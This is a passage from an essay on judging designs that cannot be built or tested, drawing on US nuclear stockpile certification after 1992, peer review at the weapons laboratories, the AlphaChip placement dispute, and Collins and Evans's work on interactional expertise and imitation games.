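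The problems found in American weapons are better evidence for the designers' claims. Miller and colleagues write that a third of the designs deployed since 1958 needed further nuclear tests after they entered service, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of these cases. The laboratories had thought each design reliable when they approved it. Some of these designs needed only an assessment and not a new design, so the figure does not mean that a third would have failed in use. The laboratories also could not explain why two production warheads, the W68 and the W84, had given lower yields than experienced designers predicted.

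Those who wrote about such problems had an obvious interest in publicising them. Members of Congress had asked Livermore for Kidder's opinion on whether the stockpile needed testing, and the laboratory's director had George Miller, the head of its weapons work, prepare a separate report. A committee also studied the question for the university that managed the laboratories, and supported Miller's main technical points. It heard from many experienced designers and saw classified material, but it advised the university's president.

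Kidder publicly disagreed with his own laboratory. His report for Congress, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, reviewed 14 designs that people often cited as proof that testing was essential, and concluded that this history had little if any relevance to the weapons in service in 1987. He thought the existing weapons were sturdy enough to be remade without test explosions. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, his argument also relied on the judgment of experienced designers. He and George Miller therefore agreed that judgment mattered but disagreed about whether it depended on continued testing. Miller later accepted, in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, that the country had kept its confidence in the weapons after 1992 without new tests.

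Neither side measured how much designers' judgment improved on the codes' predictions. Designers' belief in experience is not enough evidence, because people can be wrong about how they do something well, like the cyclists who misdescribed their own steering. While the explosions continued, the laboratory could easily have run a fair test. Before each one, it could have recorded the code's prediction, an experienced designer's correction and a newcomer's correction, then compared all three with the measured yield. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe no such comparison, so their interviews show that designers trusted experience but not how much more accurate it made them.

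## Certifying weapons that can no longer be tested

The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to certify every year that the weapons would work. The stockpile has therefore been a trial, for more than thirty years, of whether weapons can be judged on paper, while the reviewers who remember the tests have been retiring.

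Certifying existing nuclear weapons without testing them is in one respect easier than certifying new designs. US laboratories tested the existing designs before testing stopped in 1992, so reviewers mostly have to judge whether age, new parts or new materials have made the weapons worse. But the United States has not exploded a weapon since then to check whether the reviewers were right.

### What Livermore and Kidder disagreed about

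Five years before US nuclear testing stopped, physicists at Livermore wrote opposing reports on whether the stockpile could do without it. Miller and colleagues largely agreed with Ray Kidder's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* on how many designs had needed later tests. They disagreed about why those designs had developed problems and whether such problems would recur.

*No Serious Problems* (Mello 1995), a review for an advocacy group, summarised Kidder's explanation of the 14 cases he had reviewed. Kidder blamed nine on the rush to build weapons during the 1958–61 pause in testing. The other five came to light in the 1980s. Two of these weapons differed in production from the tested prototype, and nobody had tested the production version. Another two had not been tested after exposure to the rough conditions of a journey to the target. In each pair, one weapon worked and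 the other did not. The fifth failed because of an inadequately tested high explosive that no other weapon used.

Kidder dismissed these cases because the weapons of 1987 had benefited from another quarter-century of tests. Miller and colleagues rejected this kind of explanation. They argued that no nuclear weapon can be thoroughly tested, because no budget can cover testing every combination of storage, delivery and temperature.

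Kidder's account is plausible as history but less useful to a reviewer than it looks, because only later tests showed which omissions in testing had mattered. Anyone who calls the testing of a current weapon adequate is making the same kind of judgment as the people who approved the earlier weapons.

Kidder found better evidence in the test record. He found that predicted and measured yields agreed remarkably well, which he thought would be impossible if small variations in manufacture could ruin a weapon. Los Alamos had also deliberately made a plutonium core that did not meet its specification, and it worked when tested in Nevada. Aging also seemed to be a minor problem, since only one design, the W68, had developed reliability problems after more than four years in service.

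Mello also reports that Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, reviewed some 300 problems found over thirty years. Half had no effect on reliability, and fewer than a tenth would have cut the chance of reaching the certified yield by 10 percent or more. There could still have been nearly 30 of these serious problems, although the laboratories had fixed all of them.

The disagreement mattered most for remaking old weapons. Miller and colleagues thought an exact copy was impossible because batches of material vary, suppliers close, new regulations ban old processes and different people do the work. They also wrote that "a perfect specification has never yet been written." Kidder thought manufacturers could remake the weapons reliably if they used the original materials, and could eventually do so without designers who had seen a test. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los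 Alamos for 26 years, called it ridiculous to suppose anyone would ever need substitutes.

The trouble with Fogbank shows that Mark was too confident about materials. But engineers recovered the material without a nuclear explosion, which partly supports Kidder. The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest, since both expected changes to a weapon to cause problems, though Miller and colleagues thought changes were unavoidable.

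### Stockpile stewardship

The Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993. The program had to replace tests as a source of confidence in the weapons and, as GAO noted in 2006, as a way to train new designers.

*Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) describes the methods that replaced nuclear tests. Programme staff take weapons apart and inspect them for ageing. They carry out small experiments, including "subcritical" ones, which use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also run computer simulations and re-examine data from old tests.

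Designers combine the work in a computer model of each weapon. They still fit the model to old test results by adjusting numbers they call "knobs", according to the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). They then use it to calculate how a crack or a new part would affect the weapon. The laboratory directors draw on all of this for an annual assessment, and the government considers each year whether it needs to resume testing.

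Much of a weapon can still be built and tested. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts and can test them separately, together, and in flight with a dummy in place of the nuclear explosive. Mello points out that the nuclear package made up less than 5 percent of the parts in one bomb, the B83. Certifiers therefore have to rely on paper review alone for only a small share of the parts, though the weapon is useless if those parts fail.

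Simulating those parts is hard because each stage of an explosion depends on the one before, so errors carry forward. If a process has five stages that multiply together, and the code overestimates each by 5 percent, the final answer is about 28 percent too high (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). In 1987 Miller and colleagues doubted that computers would ever replace tests. Much faster computers have since let designers include finer detail, but they don't supply missing measurements.

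### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories needed a common way to express how confident they were. In 2001, they began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (National Academies, 2009). Eardley (2005), writing for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, described it as a formal way to deal with the reliability of complex systems and how much confidence to place in estimates of it.

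For each critical stage of the explosion, designers choose a quantity that has to stay above some threshold. The margin, M, is how far their best estimate of the quantity is above the threshold. The uncertainty, U, is the combined possible error in the estimate and the threshold. Designers express their confidence as the ratio M/U. At a ratio of 1, the worst case they consider plausible just reaches the threshold. They want a ratio well above 1, because U is an estimate and may be too small.

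Suppose that the first explosion in an imaginary weapon must release at least 60 units of energy to ignite the second. The code predicts 100 units, so M is 40. The designers list an uncertainty of 12 units for the behaviour of the materials, 9 for variations in manufacture and 8 for the threshold. If these are independent of one another, they combine as follows:

U = √(12² + 9² + 8²) = 17

The ratio is then 40/17, or about 2.4. If the errors might all occur together, the designers should add the uncertainties directly, which gives a U of 29 and a ratio of about 1.4.

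Suppose that cold weather reduces the energy by 45 units and that nobody has thought of this. On a cold day the weapon releases 55 units and fails, but its ratio on paper is still 2.4 because the ratio includes only the uncertainties that someone has listed. If the designers had listed a possible loss of 45 units, U would have risen to about 48 and the ratio would have fallen to 0.8, a clear warning.

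Something similar happened with the W80, the cruise missile warhead that did badly in its cold test. A ratio calculated the day before the test would probably have looked reassuring.

A high ratio can also suggest more precision than anyone has. If 17 units were two standard deviations of a bell curve, a shortfall of more than 40 would have a probability of about one in a million, but that figure would be worthless if the list of uncertainties were incomplete. The National Academies listed "unknown unknowns" among the method's serious unsolved problems, along with physical effects that the codes model crudely or leave out.

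The method still depends on designers' judgment as an official input, but it has the advantage of requiring them to write part of that judgment down. A colleague who thinks 12 units is too low for the materials can challenge that number more easily than a general feeling that the weapon will work.

### Reviewing one another's work

Review by other experts is the main defence against an incomplete list. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) estimated that each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. About half were internal, and the others included people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex.

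Los Alamos and Livermore are particularly useful to each other because they use different codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. Both teams have more reason to trust their results if they are similar, and if they differ, the teams look for the cause and often learn something about the weapon. Since 2008, each laboratory's director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to assess a weapon with that team's own models and report to the requesting director personally.

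Review by a second laboratory helps only if the two teams make different mistakes. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a fault. If their errors are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25. If their errors always coincide, because they rely on the same code, both will overlook it one time in five, and the second review adds nothing. Some observers told the Academies' committee that staff moves and shared codes might be reducing this independence. Even with separate codes, both laboratories can check them only against data from old explosions.

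In the most thorough review, in 1996 and 1997, two independent teams examined the W76's design, test history and inspection record to decide what its refurbishment should change. The laboratories then replaced this form of review with smaller ones that people found less cumbersome. The refurbishment still ran into the Fogbank problem, which emerged only when the plant tried to make the material.

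The committee called peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust." It looked for cases in which review had missed a problem and found no clear example. For the nuclear package, this is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would find out if reviewers overlooked a fault that only an explosion would reveal. The evidence is stronger for Sandia's parts, because tests continue there and can expose a reviewer's mistake, but the committee did not report on the two kinds of work separately.

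Reviews had seldom led to major corrections. The committee thought this was partly because the design teams were good and usually right. It also thought that much of the benefit came before a review, when designers redid their calculations and noticed something odd, and that designers were more likely than reviewers to find a mistake. If so, a review is valuable largely because it makes the people who know the design best look at it again, and it may achieve much less when they do not know what an error looks like.

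### Why the committee wanted prototypes

The committee was much more worried about design. The laboratories had not held a full design competition for a nuclear package since 1992. In the 2000s they had competed on paper to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they were supposed to be able to certify without a nuclear test. The contest produced original designs, but nobody built the winner, so nobody learned whether it was practical. It also left lasting resentment, partly because experts from the rival laboratories could not criticise each other's ideas before officials saw the final versions.

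Senior staff at both laboratories told the committee that paper studies alone were not enough to maintain designers' skills. One of them was James Mercer-Smith of Los Alamos, whose three nuclear tests had all succeeded, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005).

A National Academies committee recommended a design competition perhaps every five years, in which the laboratories would build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. The tests could include firing the explosives around an inert metal to see whether it moves as predicted. A few dozen people would work on each competition, and the weapon would never enter the stockpile. The committee expected critics to say that the exercise would make it easier to produce new weapons quickly and so encourage an arms race.

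A prototype would show designers whether a factory could make their design and whether the explosives worked as calculated, but not whether they had predicted the yield correctly. The committee also wanted each design to be close enough to a tested one that experts would agree it could be certified. The competitions would therefore restore some feedback but give designers no direct experience of judging how an unfamiliar weapon explodes.

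### The laser that missed its deadline

Outsiders cannot check most predictions about weapons, but they can see how well the codes perform on a related problem. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, one of the main experimental sites of stockpile stewardship, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The resulting X-rays compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. The physics and the simulation methods overlap with those for a hydrogen bomb. Ignition usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

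Livermore expected to reach ignition by the end of 2012, and its simulations supported this, but the experiments fell far short. In August 2021 one shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70 percent of the energy the lasers had delivered. Attempts to repeat it released at best about half as much, and researchers attributed much of the difference to tiny flaws in the capsules. In December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

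The missed deadline is a serious failure of paper review. Some of the best-equipped designers in the world predicted that a new design would work, then needed ten more years of experiments to make it work. The failure is less worrying for the stockpile, because the designers had no working example of laser ignition to start from, whereas every stockpiled weapon descends from a design that has exploded. The codes may be much better at predicting the effects of small changes to a working design than at predicting how a new design will perform.

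Predictions of ignition did improve. Before the successful shot, a Livermore team trained a machine learning model on many simulations, corrected it with results from earlier shots, and used it to estimate a better than 70 percent chance of ignition. One correct forecast proves little, since someone who had put the chance at 50 percent would have been only slightly more surprised. But designers at the ignition facility can still predict, test and adjust, which they can no longer do with a complete weapon.

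### Whether judgment has survived

Three years after the last test, MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether designers' judgment would survive the retirement of the people who had seen tests. If it did not, nuclear weapons might in a limited sense be "uninvented". In 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, told Slate that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would all fit in one bus. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of weapons design and testing to reach zero within about a decade.

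McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, found the same worry among the staff. Some called themselves relics and dinosaurs. An older engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how one saves "a dying culture". McNamara described what they were losing. Preparing a test could take from six months to five years and brought together physicists, chemists, engineers and machinists. Each test also let older staff show that they still had the skill. Hugh Gusterson likewise described each generation of designers as having less experience of tests than the last.

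In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara noted that the weapons programmes were remarkably healthy almost fifteen years after the last test. Many of the most experienced people had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the weapons' credibility. She concluded that the field was both more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined, and attributed the stability partly to the community's strong sense of identity and purpose.

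Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that people continually remake tacit knowledge as they work together, so it is not a fixed stock that shrinks as they retire. Stewardship has given them plenty of work. A designer who investigates a corroded part or plans a subcritical experiment is acquiring judgment, even if it differs from that of someone who worked on nuclear tests in Nevada.

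Sims is probably right that the laboratories have developed new skills, and the history of their reviews and experiments supports him. But he doesn't establish whether those skills include predicting how a changed weapon would explode, which tests used to check. McNamara's evidence doesn't settle this either, since a community can remain confident for decades because its judgment is good or because nothing has happened to contradict it, as during the 1958–61 pause in testing.

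The fear of losing tacit knowledge is not based on a measurement either. Miller and colleagues predicted in 1987 that asking scientists without test experience to judge weapons would be "a script for failure." The laboratories now largely depend on such scientists, and no failure is known. But only an explosion could reveal many of the failures they had in mind, so the lack of known failures cannot settle the argument.

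### New tests and AI

In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. A few days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Such tests were already part of stewardship. They would add evidence about components but would not show whether the reviewers had judged a complete weapon correctly.

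Resuming test explosions would provide that evidence, but a handful would provide little of it. Even ten successes in a row would leave the failure rate uncertain, and each result would apply mainly to the type of weapon and the conditions tested. The tests would reveal more about the reviewers' judgment if the laboratories recorded everyone's predictions beforehand.

The laboratories have also begun to use general-purpose AI. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Researchers could use such a model to search old reports, write code or check lists of uncertainties for omissions. They might also use it to find patterns in the test archive that retired designers knew but never wrote down.

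An AI model's predictions about weapons would be harder to check than those of the model at the ignition facility, because there are no new test explosions to correct it against. The laboratories could run a partial check by withholding the results of some old tests from the model, and from young designers who had never seen them, and asking both to predict the yields. They would have to keep the answers out of the training data and use codes that nobody had adjusted to match those tests. Even then, the exercise would mostly measure judgment about Cold War weapons as they were when new, because the archive contains few tests of aged ones.

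## What building shows that review cannot, and who can review well without it

When the United States stopped exploding nuclear devices, its weapons laboratories lost four things that review could not replace. The explosions had exposed conditions nobody had thought to list, produced results outsiders could see, helped the laboratories correct their computer codes, and trained the people who would judge the next design. Building and testing a design does the same in other fields, though it sometimes settles less than people expect. If nobody can build the design, an overseer has to find reviewers who developed their judgment another way.

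### What a build test adds

A reviewer can check only what is in the description or what someone thinks to ask about. A built device also has the properties nobody noticed, such as the length of the TEA laser's lead, which the circuit diagram left out. If the device fails a test, its builders may not be able to tell which property caused the failure, as happened to the group that gave up on its copy of the laser. But they then know they have missed something, which they could not have learned by rereading the drawings.

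An overseer who cannot follow a design can often still see whether the finished product works. But Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, mention two public crash tests that they think many witnesses did not know how to interpret. In one, a train hit a flask for carrying nuclear fuel and did not damage it. In the other, a plane burst into flames as it hit the ground, although it carried kerosene designed not to form a mist. The first test showed that the flask could survive one sort of crash, but not that it could survive others. The second did not prove that the special fuel was useless, because ordinary fuel might have burned worse.

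Outsiders can also mistake a simulation for a result. In a 2008 study of Hawk-Eye, the system that reconstructs the ball's path in tennis and cricket, Collins and Evans warned that viewers could take the reconstruction for exactly what happened, because the display did not draw attention to measurement error (abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page). An overseer who watches a realistic simulation of a new machine could make the same mistake and believe that the machine had been built and tested when it had only been reviewed on paper.

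Results also improve later reviews. When designers adjust a model to fit a test, everyone who uses the model afterwards benefits, including people reviewing designs that will never be built. Reviewers improve too, provided they predicted the result before seeing it.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much each kind of evidence can add. Suppose 30 percent of the designs submitted would work, and a reviewer passes 90 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest. Out of 100 designs, the reviewer passes 27 of the 30 good ones and 35 of the 70 bad ones, so 27/(27 + 35), or about 44 percent, of the designs that pass would work.

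A second reviewer with the same blind spot passes the same 62 designs and adds no information. If the second reviewer has the same error rates but makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance that a design works rises to 58 percent once it passes both reviews. Suppose engineers instead build the 62 designs that passed the first review, and the build test wrongly fails 5 percent of the designs that work and wrongly passes 5 percent of those that don't. A design that passes the build test then has a 94 percent chance of working.

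| What a design has passed | Good designs left | Bad designs left | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One review | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| Two reviews with the same blind spot | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| Two independent reviews | 24.3 | 17.5 | 58% |
| One review and a build test | 25.7 | 1.8 | 94% |

The build test adds so much because bad designs rarely pass it. A good design is 1.8 times as likely as a bad one to pass the review (0.9/0.5), but 19 times as likely to pass the build test (0.95/0.05). Each independent check that a design passes multiplies the odds that it works by that check's ratio, so matching one build test would take about five more independent reviews (1.8⁵ ≈ 19). Requiring a design to pass all six reviews would reject nearly half of the good designs (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

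Even this weak review is worth having if building is expensive, because it cuts the number of designs to build from 100 to 62 and loses only three good ones. But an organisation that wants its reviewers to learn from those three mistakes has to build some of the 38 rejected designs, and so spend money on designs it expects to fail.

The starting figure of 30 percent is close to the success rate of AI agents in chip design. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) describes 396 runs in which six agents designed chips from specification to physical layout. Of the final submissions, 25.0 percent of the digital designs and 35.2 percent of the analogue ones met the requirements. Some agents struggled to keep a design valid while trying to improve it. The evaluators used functional tests, physical checks and simulation but did not manufacture the chips, so the share that would work in silicon could be lower.

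### Faults that a test misses

An error rate of 5 percent is plausible only for faults that show up quickly. Suppose every bad design in the example has a fault that appears in one use out of a hundred, and engineers try each device 20 times. A bad device has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, chance of getting through all 20 trials. Passing the build test then raises the chance that a design works from 44 percent to only 47 percent, a smaller gain than a second independent review would give. The engineers would need about 300 trials of each device to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

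More trials do not help with a fault that takes ten years to develop. Engineers can try to speed up ageing, for instance by heating the parts, but they have to assume that heat damages them the same way time does, and someone has to judge that assumption on paper.

### When people disagree about whether the apparatus works

A build test also settles little if people cannot agree on what counts as success. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, developed the first instruments meant to detect gravitational waves, and claimed to have detected some. Nobody confirmed the claim. In 1972 Collins visited laboratories working on the problem to trace how the skill of building a detector spread, as he had done with the laser. He told Physics Today that he realised at the end of the trip that the plan had failed. He could not tell which laboratories had a working detector,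 because the physicists themselves disagreed about that.

This was the experimenter's regress, the same circular problem that made the low sapphire readings hard to interpret. A good detector would register waves as strong as those Weber reported if they existed, and nothing if they did not. Physicists who did not already know whether the waves existed could not use a detector's result to decide whether it was good.

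The regress follows from tacit knowledge. According to Cardiff University's summary of the argument, the instructions for an experiment always leave something out, so nobody can be sure that a second team has done it properly. If the second team finds nothing, either the effect does not exist or the team made a mistake.

According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, Collins thinks that there is usually no rational way out of the regress, and that scientists end the argument by other means, including rhetoric. Nautilus' *Gravity waves and neutrinos* gives the critics' reasoning more credit. Weber had reported coincidences, in which two detectors seemed to respond to the same wave, but the data came from times four hours apart, and a real wave would have reached both detectors almost at once. By 1975 physicists agreed that Weber had not substantiated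 the claim.

This objection did not depend on whether anyone else's detector worked, so it broke the circle. Collins is right that repeating the experiment was not enough, but the physicists could still have had good reason for their conclusion. Here, careful review of the data settled a question that building more detectors had left open.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A recent dispute in chip design also depended on whether critics had repeated the work competently. Macros are the large blocks on a chip, such as memory arrays, and their positions affect its speed, power use and cost. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine learning system could arrange them in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. The system, now called AlphaChip, learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) from a score that combines estimates of wiring length, density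 and congestion. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other influences on quality, such as power delivery, so a layout with a good score may still make a poor chip.

Early in 2023 a group of academics reported that older methods did better. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for the method's inventors that the academics had not run the method properly. They said the academics had not pre-trained the system on other chip designs, and compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. The academics had also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, used half as many graphics processors, stopped the training too early, and tested the system on older chip technology.

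The academics then reran the comparison to answer the objections one by one. For *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, current version from about November 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's own pre-trained model, used 256 processes to collect experience, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Citing Google's own publications, they argued that more processes would speed up training without improving the result.

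The main alternative was simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and becomes steadily less likely to accept ones that make the layout worse. It scored better than AlphaChip in six of nine comparisons and produced shorter wiring in seven, although AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of how late signals arrive. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one design, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing.

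Cheng and colleagues also had evidence that they were running AlphaChip correctly. On the one Google chip design that is public, their runs scored better than Google's published reference run. Checking the apparatus on a case where both sides accept the answer is a good way to escape the regress, but this check covers only one design. When they pre-trained the system themselves, following Google's instructions, it scored worse than Google's pre-trained model. Google may have used better training data, or the academics may have missed something that the instructions left out. By November 2025 Google had still not released all the data and code, which made it hard for outsiders to find out.

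Goldie and colleagues also pointed to Google's manufactured chips. Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in one of its AI chips in 2020, 15 in another in 2021, and 25 in a third in 2022. Even after the layouts were beating human experts on the standard measures, the inventors worked for a long time to win the trust of the team responsible for the chips. That team had to avoid unnecessary risks, so its decision to use the layouts is strong evidence that they are good enough.

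Building chips with AlphaChip's layouts is stronger evidence that the layouts work than that they are better than the alternatives. To show by building that they are better, Google would have to make the same chip twice, with different layouts. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat human experts by a growing margin in each generation, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's own designs.

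People on both sides also had a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own method. Kahng was the senior author of an earlier placement program that the *Nature* paper reported beating, and another critic, Igor Markov, worked for a company that licenses competing software. After investigating the complaints, *Nature* published an addendum in 2024 and let the paper stand. The academics' second comparison is the best evidence that outsiders can check. It favours the critics on public designs but cannot show how well AlphaChip works inside Google.

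### Learning to talk like a builder

Most reviewers have never done exactly the work they judge. Collins and Robert Evans, a colleague at Cardiff University, call the ability to do the work of a field contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's talk and reasoning without the ability to do its work. Collins and Evans argue that people can acquire this fluency by talking with practitioners for long enough. They don't think books or classroom teaching can replace these conversations, because fluent speakers rely on tacit knowledge too. In their view, peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without interactional expertise.

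Collins and Evans's boldest claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that no test involving language alone could distinguish someone with the highest level of interactional expertise from someone who does the work. They accept that this may be wrong. They did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people in 2007, and were surprised that they could not find where it failed.

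Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, came to disagree with them. He had studied three Japanese–Portuguese interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one over more than 30 years. The interpreters became fluent in steelmaking, but they did much of their talking close to the work. Ribeiro and a co-author, Lima, argued that all deep understanding must rest on practice. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) replied that being near the work speeds up learning but is not essential.

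It is hard to test who is right because people who spend years talking to practitioners usually see them at work too. Collins himself visited many laboratories. The disagreement matters little when choosing a reviewer, since both sides would prefer someone who has spent years around the work to someone who has only read about it.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group sends questions to another member and to a pretender, then tries to tell from the answers which is which. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found that colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, since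 few of them had spent much time with the rare people who have it.

Collins also took the test, after about a decade of close contact with gravitational-wave physicists. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how it worked. A physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two mistook Collins for the physicist. *Nature* reported the result in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges".

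The test was easier to pass because the rules excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited obvious signs of style out of the answers. The two judges who made a choice are weak evidence, because two people guessing at random would both choose Collins a quarter of the time. The result mainly shows that seven questions without mathematics were too few for most specialists to find a difference.

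By 2015 Collins was attending only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he suspected his expertise had faded. He repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. Each answer earned one to four points, for a maximum of 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's research | Marked by two other social scientists |
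|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's research | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists ranked Collins just below themselves and well above the astronomers and astrophysicists in their department. General training in physics was therefore a poor substitute for years of conversation with specialists.

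The marks given by less expert readers matter more for oversight. The social scientists without special knowledge gave every group between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell the specialists from people who knew little about the subject. Two physicists from a university that did not concentrate on gravitational waves did not do much better, and one gave marks that were close to random. The groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests an overseer without interactional expertise may be unable to recognise a good answer, let alone a good design.

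Collins also marked the answers. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins thought the specialists had got it wrong because they left out the source he considered most important, changes in the air's gravitational pull as wind alters its density. After many enquiries, he found that he was ten years out of date. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. A reviewer who has left a field can still sound like an expert while relying on outdated views.

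### From talking to predicting

The specialists could mark these answers from what they already knew. A reviewer of a new design has to predict something nobody knows yet, and the imitation game does not test that ability. It may also have left some of the physicists' own knowledge untested, because the questions gave them no chance to use it.

Collins once came closer to reviewing an unproven design. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments whose arms are four kilometres long. The team had a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins put the case of Robert Spero, a scientist on the project, who thought the team needed more basic research on noise before it could build the large instruments with confidence.

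Barish answered that the prototype had already reduced the noise to the level that LIGO needed. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length by a tiny fraction, h = ΔL/L, so an arm 100 times longer can detect a fraction 100 times smaller if the instruments can detect the same ΔL. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the large instruments would need to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could bring new noise, but expected this to be a tedious technical problem, not a fundamental one.

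Collins could not have done the calculations or built any of the apparatus, but he had found a real gap in the argument. It is less clear that he could have judged how much it mattered. LIGO made the first accepted detection in 2015, which supports Barish's optimism, though it does not show how much unexpected noise the team had to overcome. In the laser study, go-betweens who had the details but had never built a laser likewise could not get others' lasers working.

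Collins himself wrote that interactional expertise is hardly ever enough for this kind of judgment. His reason was that Barish had to act on the decision and answer for it, whereas nothing depended on what Collins thought. Unlike Collins, an overseer who approves a design is responsible for the decision, but may not have Barish's experience.

Experience in another field may give reviewers some of what they lack. According to a Cardiff University summary, two directors of large scientific projects explained in interviews how they made technical decisions in sciences to which they had never contributed. Collins and his co-author Gary Sanders concluded that the directors combined interactional expertise with "referred expertise", which comes from having worked in a different field. Someone who has built other complicated machines knows from experience how a confident plan can go wrong. Geoffrey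 Taylor, who helped the Los Alamos physicists with hydrodynamics, had this kind of experience.

Insiders also know whose work to take seriously. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his early detections to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that no one else had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility. An outsider couldn't have learned this from the paper. In 2015 it still passed the software that screens submissions to a physics preprint server.

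A reader without this knowledge can do great harm. After reading papers on the toxicity of AZT, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa stopped public hospitals from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. According to the Cardiff summary of Martin Weinel's research, Mbeki treated the claims of a few maverick scientists as a serious contribution to the debate, although mainstream scientists accepted that the drug was effective. But an author's reputation is only indirect evidence about a design. The physicists could safely ignore Weber's paper because they already had good reasons to doubt the detections. Reviewers who rely on reputation alone would also reject a good idea from somebody they distrust.

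### The certainty trough

People close to a technology may be surer of it than the people who do the work. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance. The engineers and scientists who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy knew its weaknesses and had doubts. People who were committed to the programme but only used the evidence were the most certain. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival technologies had the strongest doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

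The argument over LIGO fits this pattern, since Spero was less sure than the director. So does the complaint of veteran weapons designers that young people really believed the codes. But MacKenzie sketched the trough from interviews and did not measure how confident people were or how often they were right. Confidence can also be justified, as Barish's largely was. People who do the work can be too confident as well. For example, the Livermore physicists who expected their laser to reach ignition by 2012 were relying on their own laboratory's simulations.

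Interactional expertise does not always protect against the trough. People who learn a field through conversation may hear the doubts that practitioners share, as Collins heard Spero's, or they may hear only the confident version that managers give to visitors. An overseer should therefore ask the people who ran the tests and calculations what worries them, rather than rely on the project head's summary.

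To measure this directly, researchers could ask builders, interactional experts and committed users how likely each design is to work before anyone builds it, and then compare the forecasts with the results. The imitation games included no such forecasts, although researchers have since collected them for AI experiments. Until someone does the same for physical designs, an overseer has better evidence that interactional experts ask good questions than that they can predict which designs will fail.

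## Whether AI systems can gain craft knowledge

A language model can discuss lasers or steelmaking fluently, much as Collins could discuss gravitational waves, but it has never handled an instrument. Whether it could also have the know-how of people who build things depends partly on what that know-how requires, which philosophers and sociologists disagreed about long before such models existed.

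### Whether skill needs a body or a community

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people respond to a whole situation rather than following rules, even unconscious ones. He thought they could do this because their bodies and needs make some parts of the situation matter to them. His main target was programs made of explicit rules. Part of his argument does not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples, but Dreyfus later doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs.

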